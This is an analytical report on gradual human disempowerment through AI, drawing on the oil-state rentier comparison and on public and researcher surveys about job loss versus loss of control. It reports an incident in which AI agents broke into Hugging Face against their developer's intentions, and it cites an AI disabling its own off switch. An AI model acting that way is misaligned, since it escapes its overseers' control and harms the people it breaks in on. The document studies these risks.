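According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies therefore compete to please the same people they employ. If pay shrank and nobody redistributed the profits, companies would have less reason to produce what those people wanted, and governments would collect less tax from their wages and more from AI companies.

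A strike would lose much of its force if AI companies replaced workers as the main source of government revenue. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If half the workforce stopped working and spending for a month, the government would lose about $3.30 of every $100 it raises in a year. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers supplied only $20, the same strike would cost the government about 80 cents. Employers would also lose little, because AI agents would keep doing the work.

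Refusing to serve would also matter less if machines replaced police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, who may refuse an order or let a coup succeed. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president still has to convince a lot of soldiers, but would need only administrator access if the army consisted of robots.

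Institutions would then respond less to citizens, even if elections continued. For example, Drago and Laine write that parents may always prefer human teachers, but that a state that earns nothing from an educated workforce has no economic reason to pay for schools. The state would also lose less by taking away civil liberties.

Duvenaud thinks governments might feel they had to take away people's freedom to protest. Democracies can tolerate people who block roads, he told Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, because most people have jobs to go to. He thought a state would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population had time to protest all day and it let them. Wiblin noticed a tension, since this suggests that people would have more power to cause trouble than before. Duvenaud agreed, and said governments would crack down for that reason.

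### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can influence both governments and public opinion. This could make it harder for the state to protect people from the economy, or for public opinion to protect them from the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both. AI companies could do the same to defend automation, and the resulting profits would pay for more lobbying.

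*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a remedy for lost work can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would escape poverty, but the state would gain economic leverage over them because they would depend on it and it would no longer depend on them. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people keep shifting the problem this way in conversation. They say the state will handle redistribution, then that democratic culture will control the state, then that some economic measure will protect the culture. He thinks each reply is reasonable alone, but that people who give them overlook how a falling need for humans would weaken all these systems at once.

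Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly consumed most of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as it ruined people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point. In its account, people with distorted values elect governments that regulate badly, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts values further. If so, people could lose power while nearly everyone still had a job, and employment figures could not serve as a warning.

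In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Absolute disempowerment would be far more severe, as people could not reliably obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses would outbid them. It would also require much more to go wrong, including the failure of every scheme for sharing the wealth.

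### What oil states show

Both pairs of claims, about money and about responsiveness, rely on a comparison with states funded by oil. Political scientists call these rentier states because they collect rent from a resource instead of taxing what their citizens produce. A ruler with oil money can pay the army and reward the elite without asking the public for much, and so has less need to give the public a say in government.

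Some of the evidence fits the intelligence curse. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions. However, in the 2018 version of the review, Ross noted considerable disagreement about how resource wealth causes harm, and the intelligence curse depends on one particular mechanism.

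Others doubt that the resource curse exists. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) compared countries with their own past instead of with each other, and found no link between reliance on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. They explain in the published version (2011) that comparisons between countries can mislead because lasting differences, such as weak courts, might both keep a country undemocratic and prevent it from developing any industry except oil.

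In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined the same data, which start in 1800. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments of developing countries captured oil profits that foreign companies had previously taken. On this account, oil harms democracy when the money reaches the ruler. That complicates the comparison with AI, because most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If AI sold from abroad displaced their workers, their governments would lose wage taxes and gain little in return, so they would be poorer but still dependent on their citizens.

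*The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two countries that show how much oil states can differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman among states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

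Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, arguing that rulers who face a credible threat build welfare states. Drago and Laine argue that the incentive to neglect people remains, and that a ruler who gave in to threats could later return to repression. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts much less threatening. In any case, Omanis got hospitals but not the power to replace the sultan, so Oman is a good example of Pettit's kind master.

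Norway is the more encouraging example. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided this decline. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil.

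The record on oil therefore gives much stronger support to a warning that AI revenue could help dictators stay in power than to a prediction that established democracies would fall. But no oil state has tested the whole argument. Norwegians, for example, still work, pay taxes on their wages and serve in the army. Oil also runs out, whereas AI revenue would have no comparable end. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, which followed countries through boom and bust over sixty years, reports that governments became more democratic as oil production fell.

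### The pensioner's vote

The example of pensioners suggests that people can keep a great deal of power after they stop working, since governments still fear them. According to The Political Quarterly, a 2017 plan to pay for social care by taxing property contributed to the British prime minister Theresa May losing her parliamentary majority. Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026) argues that power in America lies more with voters and the wealthy than with politicians, so younger politicians may change little if both groups are old.

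Pensioners show that a vote can protect a minority that doesn't work, but we can't infer from their case whether it would protect a population in which almost nobody worked. Pensioners live among workers, and a government that cut them off would alarm everyone who expected to grow old, including its soldiers and taxpayers. Many pensioners also have homes and savings from their working lives, which a young person who never found a job would not have.

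Another article in The Political Quarterly argues that older voters punish governments for threatening pensions or letting prices rise, but much less for slow growth, so governments neglect investment in people's skills. If all citizens lived on a state income, they might likewise keep their political influence and use it to defend that income. Duvenaud fears that they would then fight each other over it, like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for a fixed amount of food. He concedes that this is not decisive, because they might also persuade the government to raise the total.

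A tax on AI could fund that income. *Position* recommends a token tax, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process, and suggests passing it early, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But the more such a tax raised, the more the state's finances would resemble those of an oil state. Acting early still makes sense, because a right to income that voters established while the state needed them would be harder to withdraw than a favour granted later. Drago and Laine doubt that one country could do this alone, because it might fall behind others that taxed AI less. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and they regard taxes and limits on AI mostly as stopgaps.

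### Power for the owners

If AI replaced workers, its owners might gain whatever power everyone else lost. Geoffrey Hinton described the economic side when he predicted that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). He blamed capitalism for this, not AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries about the political side. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, she argues that a small group with vast AI workforces could gain extreme power without a coup, by bypassing checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed.

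This would be domination by people, which fits Pettit's definition better than domination by AI does. The owners would be agents who knew they had power, and the public could not contest how they used it. Job displacement would have removed the public's bargaining power even if researchers had kept control of every AI system. A reader could accept every step of the argument from lost jobs to lost influence over the state and conclude that the danger is a human oligarchy.

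Duvenaud doubts that the owners would stay in charge. He compares them with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings, too, once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Owners who understood little of what their AI companies did might keep their titles and lose their influence in the same way. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could own property and sit in Parliament. AI systems would need some equivalent of those rights, or enough practical control to do without them. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep at least a small share of the income forever.

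*How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses the same issue in law. It proposes "A-corps", human-owned legal entities for AI agents, and responds to the objection that they would speed up disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automating labour will have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political. That reply is fair but incomplete, because it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the political institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

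### Does competition leave a choice?

The argument is much weaker if companies and governments can decline to hand over decisions to AI. Drago and Laine think competition often removes that choice in the long run, and they borrow an example from research on ancient states. Bronze was scarce, so it armed only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield and concentrated power. Iron later armed whole infantries, and power spread out again. On this view, states treat people well when doing so helps them compete, and AI could mean that it no longer does. Duvenaud expects voters to elect one party after another that promises to protect their jobs, and expects each party to find no workable way to slow automation.

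Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this way of thinking technologically deterministic. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. People who expect AI to take their work and power may organise against it long before it can, so their fear could change the outcome.

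The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and international agreements, and Duvenaud expects so much unrest that governments would suppress it. They share Jedlička's expectation of conflict but are far more pessimistic about who would win. But Jedlička is right that they give much less attention to the forces against automation than to the forces for it. Employers and governments already face competition, yet democracies have banned child labour and limited working hours. Those rules survived partly because many countries adopted them, and Kulveit and colleagues say limits on AI would also need to be adopted by many countries.

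*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different criticism, questioning the argument's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they do not, people have less power to lose than Kulveit and colleagues think, but also less power to defend what they have. In his post, Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if AI does not suddenly escape control first.

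### Four cases

Citizens can lose either work or control without losing the other. The table gives an imagined country for each combination. Control here means that citizens can still correct both their government and the AI systems it relies on.

| | Citizens keep control | Citizens lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people keep their work** | AI makes nurses, builders and accountants more productive, and voters can restrict it | Officials keep their jobs but approve AI-drafted decisions that neither they nor voters can assess or reverse |
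| **Most people lose their work** | Citizens live on dividends from AI companies and regularly vote out governments that mismanage them | The government lives on AI revenue, automated police stop protests, and citizens accept whatever income it grants |

Slavery is a starker example of work without control than the table gives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how a milder version could arise with AI. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win business while their output reflects people's values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still employed. No full example exists of people losing work and keeping control, but Norway's fund shows that voters can manage a large income that few of them earned.

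Falling employment and pay among experienced workers would show a country moving down the table, as would a lasting fall in labour's 60 percent share of output. Movement to the right is harder to detect. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would take a rise towards the 30 percent that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75 percent, as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway is a healthy democracy, so such a rise could show that a state needs its citizens less, but not that they have lost control of it.

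Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, how complex laws have become, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The last measure comes closest to a test. If voters want a limit on AI that the largest AI companies oppose, and the limit passes and takes effect, voters still have control even if many of them are unemployed. If several governments in a row win office by promising such a limit and none enacts it, Duvenaud's prediction looks more plausible, even if unemployment is low.

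Another way to distinguish rule by the owners from loss of control to the machines would be to see whether AI systems stop doing something profitable when a company's directors order them to. If the systems stop, people still hold the power, though perhaps only the few on the board.

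## Which fear do the public hold more strongly?

When a survey covers both fears, more Americans usually worry about jobs than about AI taking control or killing everyone. But the gap ranges from 37 percentage points to almost nothing, depending on what pollsters ask. In one survey, more people worried about the end of the human race than about their own jobs.

Two polls from the spring of 2023 show how much the results depend on the question asked. YouGov, a polling company, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults related questions and estimated that 22 percent of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten. It also estimated that only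 4 percent would name AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war.

These figures are compatible. Someone who thought AI had a one in fifty chance of killing everyone could reasonably be very concerned, call extinction unlikely, and name nuclear war as its most likely cause. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" might mean that people think an outcome is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. To measure anxiety alone, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI, and 72 percent worried only a little or not at all.

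Answers about work vary just as much, partly because a question can be about the respondent's own job or everyone's. In a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 American adults, reported by MarketingProfs, 36 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same survey, 72 percent were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut, so at most 28 percent were. Retired people have no job to lose, so these figures do not show that workers feared extinction more than losing their jobs.

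Figures are much higher for questions about the whole country. A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 U.S. adults in June 2026 found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But people can expect fewer jobs without fearing that outcome, as someone two years from retirement might.

The answer options also affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general feeling about AI. In Pew's survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. By contrast, in a poll with almost no one in between, 42 percent of Americans called AI good for society and 57 percent called it bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,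 oppose more data centers*). Roser found more negative than positive views in every survey, so the direction of opinion is much more reliable than the size of the gap.

### Britain before ChatGPT

In a study published in 2019, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked the same questions about both fears. Respondents who had heard of AI read, in random order, eight short descriptions of what it might do, covering the four hopes and four fears in Cave and Dihal's classification. They said whether they had come across each idea before, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true.

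More people recognised obsolescence than uprising (55 percent against 44), more were concerned about it (51 against 45), and more thought it likely (35 against 30). Only scores of 1 to 3 counted as concern. The average score was 3 for both fears, so the typical respondent felt about equally bad about each. But people expected obsolescence to affect them sooner. Among those aged 35 to 54, 40 percent thought it would affect them personally within their lifetime, compared with 23 percent for uprising.

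The six-point lead in concern is less certain than it looks. The description of obsolescence mentioned people becoming too reliant on machines, which would replace the need for humans "in jobs, relationships and socialising". Cave and colleagues acknowledge that including relationships was an oversight, because they had meant to cover them under alienation. Alienation also worried 51 percent, so some of the concern about obsolescence may have had nothing to do with work.

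The survey item on uprising stated that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", without mentioning revolt or death. This wording is close to domination in Pettit's sense, and closer than that of most later polls, which tend to be about extinction. On this evidence, British people's fear that machines would become more powerful than them was nearly as widespread as their fear of being replaced.

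Cave and colleagues also asked open questions, which people answered in their own words. When asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 7.7 percent expressed anxiety, far fewer than agreed that the survey's own descriptions were frightening. Many of the anxious answers were only a word, such as "scary" or "creepy", but one person felt "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

Few studies allow a comparison between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that only about a tenth covered several countries, while more than a quarter were about the United States. It also found that empirical studies had almost entirely ignored artificial general intelligence, which roughly matches advanced AI.

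Americans seem more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. Pew's question did not separate fear of unemployment from fear of domination. Most figures that separate them are American, so they are a poor guide to how people elsewhere rank the two fears.

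### Jobs, control and extinction in American polls

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned by far the largest survey with figures for both fears. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried.

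On that generous definition, 64 percent worried about job loss, which came first in every state. Cognitive dependency, in which people can no longer think for themselves without AI, followed at 56 percent. The fear that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation came last on the list, at 27 percent. The text of Anthropic's report doesn't give that figure, but The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* takes it from a chart in the report.

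Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI, although it isn't obvious which result it would have preferred, since its chief executive has warned of both job loss and loss of control. It also chose the list and the wording. The last item combined loss of control with the end of civilisation, so people who feared the first without expecting the second may not have ticked it. People also tend to tick fewer items on a long list than they endorse when an interviewer raises each one separately, which may be why 27 percent is lower than any of YouGov's figures for concern about the end of the human race. None of this explains why respondents chose job loss so much more often from the same list.

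A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026 found a similar gap. The Pulse of NH reports that 65 percent of the 2,545 adults surveyed saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The extinction figure is remarkably high, but it is about half the figure for jobs.

The gap disappeared in late September, when the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both.

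Respondents could easily call both goals important because they did not have to choose between them. But only about half attached the same importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. People can also want the government to prevent a disaster they think unlikely, as most people who live near a nuclear power station presumably do. Eight in ten Americans could therefore want human control of AI even if only a third saw a high risk of extinction.

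When people have to choose between the two, they seem to fear unemployment more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked voters which worried them more, disruption in the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy, though the article does not give the margin. "Disruption in the economy" is broader than job loss, since it could include a stock market crash.

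*Politico*'s mid-September poll of 2,064 adults and the ABC poll agree fairly well about how many people see a serious danger of extinction from AI. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of *Politico*'s respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The first two groups total 37 percent, close to the ABC figure of 33. News reports reached a majority of 63 percent only by including the moderate group, and "moderate" could mean almost any probability.

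Only some of these surveys give a figure for each fear.

| Survey | When | Sample | What the figures count | Work | Control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | Published 2019 | 1,078 people in Britain | Scores of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited | 51% (machines replace the need for people in jobs and relationships) | 45% (computers become more powerful than people) |
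| YouGov, as reported by MarketingProfs | November to December 2024 | 1,110 American adults | Very or somewhat concerned | At most 28% (own job or hours) | 36% (end of the human race) |
| Anthropic | November to December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | At least somewhat worried | 64% (job loss) | 27% (rogue AI destroys civilisation) |
| AP-NORC, as reported by the Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | 2,140 American adults | Extremely or very important for the government | About 80% (protecting workers) | About 80% (human control of AI) |
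| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, as reported by The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | 2,545 American adults | High risk | 65% (many jobs eliminated) | 33% (human extinction) |

Fear of unemployment leads by the most in surveys where the alternative is a catastrophe. The two fears are close in the British and AP-NORC surveys, where the alternative is a loss of power or control. Five surveys with different questions can't prove that the wording explains this difference, but it would make sense if many people feared losing their say without expecting everyone to die. Polls that measure fear of domination only by asking about extinction would then underestimate it.

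Two other results support this. In the ABC poll, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost as many as saw a high risk to jobs. Cognitive dependency likewise came second in Anthropic's survey. But dependence on a tool is closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to domination.

For most people, this dependence seems to be a worry about the future. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. People who already rely on AI apparently worry less about depending on it.

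In a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Anthropic's respondents also picked criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than rogue AI. Misuse can also lead to domination, so a low figure for rogue AI does not mean that people feel safe from domination.

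### Worry that does not reach the ballot

People can worry about a problem without thinking it important compared with others. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks among people's concerns. Both fears look much weaker on that measure.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted around the start of June. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off their list, so only about 2 percent expected it and listed AI. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 percent among all voters. Expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a political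 priority.

One explanation is that many people who call extinction from AI "likely" do not firmly believe it. They rarely think about the question, and "likely" is an easy way to express unease. Rethink Priorities had the same doubt about its own results and warned that pollsters might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". It also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good overall predicted daily worry better than believing in extinction did, perhaps because a lost job is easier to imagine.

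People may also think that ranking AI higher would achieve nothing. In the British survey, 62 percent disagreed that they could influence how AI developed, and one respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, similarly told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. His main concern was jobs, including his own, because he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock, but he also brought up *Terminator*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, which gives them little reason to base their vote on it.

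The 6 percent probably underestimates the fear of unemployment more than the fear of domination. Voters who expect software to take their jobs can choose jobs or the economy as their top issue, since such lists usually include them, while voters who expect AI to take over can express that fear only by choosing AI.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI could quickly matter more to voters if the danger became real to them, as happened with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but gave little indication of how much the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. The comparison fits unemployment better than loss of control, because voters can respond to a wave of layoffs at the next election, but it might be too late for an election to help once a loss of control became obvious.

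### Age, income and party

Young Americans used to be less pessimistic about AI and jobs than middle-aged people, but they have now caught up. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it was 63 percent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a faster rise in pessimism about the next ten years, from 62 to 75 percent of adults under 30 in a single year, although people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic, at 84 percent. The fall in junior hiring gives young people some reason for their pessimism.

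Age differences in the fear of domination are less clear. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that younger adults were more likely to think AI might cause extinction. Questions about the pace of development give contradictory results. In a May 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. Young adults may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two polls may have sampled different groups of them.

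Income seems to matter little. In the ABC poll, majorities at every income level saw a high risk to jobs, and similar majorities expected AI to increase inequality. Education makes more difference. Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those with at most a high school education. This fits the fact that language models can do more of a lawyer's work than a roofer's.

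Yet 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who never used it. Anthropic, which would like more people to use AI, mentions that practice may build useful skills and reveal what AI cannot do. It is equally possible that optimists take up AI more readily, or that some people avoid it because they see it as a threat to their work. Anthropic's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

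Democrats and Republicans now differ more over extinction than over jobs. Anthropic found that 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried about job loss. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was narrower in *Politico*'s poll. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and that the two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain.

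This division is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", may have discouraged his supporters from becoming more concerned. If so, he has not persuaded them to stop valuing human control, which Republicans in the AP-NORC poll considered about as important as Democrats did.

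### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave Americans a real case of AI systems acting against their developer's intentions. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for slower AI development. The polls by *Politico* and CBS came within days of the September events. Neither poll can show on its own that fear had risen, though their results look dramatic.

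Comparing different polls can be very misleading. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, and in September 64 percent told AP-NORC the same. Anyone who treated these polls as a single series would conclude that the break-in had calmed people down. To detect a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question repeatedly, and few have done so for long, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out.

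YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best available series on the more extreme fear. Concern fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in late 2024. According to a later YouGov report, it began to rise again after March 2025, more than a year before the break-in. The large increase among liberals by September 2026 could therefore have come mostly from events before the break-in. The figures for conservatives are also hard to interpret, because they are almost the same in 2023 and 2026, but if conservatives' concern also fell in 2024, it must have risen since.

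Reuters and Ipsos asked a broader question every few weeks, so their poll is better for detecting a sudden change. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of 1,277 adults thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. The August poll also came after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the news. Respondents could also have been thinking of data centres, cheating in schools or lost jobs.

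The fear of domination may well have risen that summer, but repeated survey questions do not yet show that it did. There is better evidence that more people expect unemployment. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, far more than chance would explain. Pew's question about the next 20 years showed a seven-point rise between 2024 and June 2026. Both increases came before the break-in, so it cannot explain them.

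## What do AI researchers fear, and how far are they from the public?

AI researchers fear unemployment less than the public does, and few name a machine takeover as their main worry. They more often name people's misuse of AI, such as fraud or propaganda. Yet close to half give at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These results come from two surveys, each with thousands of respondents, whose organisers have a fairly low opinion of each other's methods.

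### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, runs the better-known survey. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports their answers.

All respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist one day. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

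Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 47 percent of those who saw it said at least 10 percent. The second specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and 51 percent said at least 10 percent. The third covered only the next hundred years, and 41 percent said at least 10 percent.

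Answers to the second question were slightly higher than answers to the first. They should have been lower, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain the four-point gap. Respondents may also find a disaster easier to believe in when the question includes a cause.

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the survey cannot separate fear of death from fear of permanent domination. A researcher who expected everyone to die would give a high number, but so might one who expected people to live comfortably forever under machines they could not overrule. Headlines that said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result.

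In another part of the survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 percent for AI that manipulates public opinion and 73 percent for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations, but only 47 percent for a near-full automation of labour that would leave most people economically powerless. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked a little above this automation scenario, and AI systems that reduce people's role in making decisions ranked just below it. The researchers were therefore about equally concerned about unemployment and domination, and much more concerned about misuse.

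Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what some leading AI systems might be like in 2043. Of eleven traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. Many researchers evidently doubt that AI would seek power in the way Russell's coffee machine does when it disables its off switch.

### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities hid how uncertain and varied their opinions were. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before journal review. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

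One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, which the team refined and then applied to the rest. Each answer could fall into up to three categories. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. Jobs came fourth, at 7.1 percent. Alignment and control, which covers whether AI systems share human values and stay under human control, came in at 4.0 percent and existential risk at 3.4 percent, both behind hype.

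O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3 percent put existential risk first. That figure is accurate, but it understates the fear of domination, which their scheme also records under alignment and control and under disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together, the three codes would cover 8.4 percent of answers if no answer carried more than one of them, and 4.0 percent if they overlapped as much as possible. Some overlap is likely, because the shares for all the codes add up to about 137 percent.

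The 7.1 percent for jobs falls inside that range. The London survey therefore can't show which fear more researchers put first, but it does show that each was the main worry of fewer than one in ten. A further 3.9 percent worried about the concentration of power in a few hands, which could lead to domination by people. One respondent, whose answer the team coded as malicious use, specifically ruled out a rogue superintelligence and feared what armies, companies and criminals would do with much more "stupid" AI.

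### One researcher, two answers

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Lena, a speech recognition researcher, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, probably after she retires. She is also almost certain that faked recordings, some made with methods like hers, will disrupt an election within a few years.

A researcher could tell AI Impacts that an extremely bad outcome has a 5 percent chance, and tell the London team that her main worry is deepfakes. One newspaper could then correctly count her among the majority of researchers who give such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and another could correctly count her among the 97 percent who do not put existential risk first.

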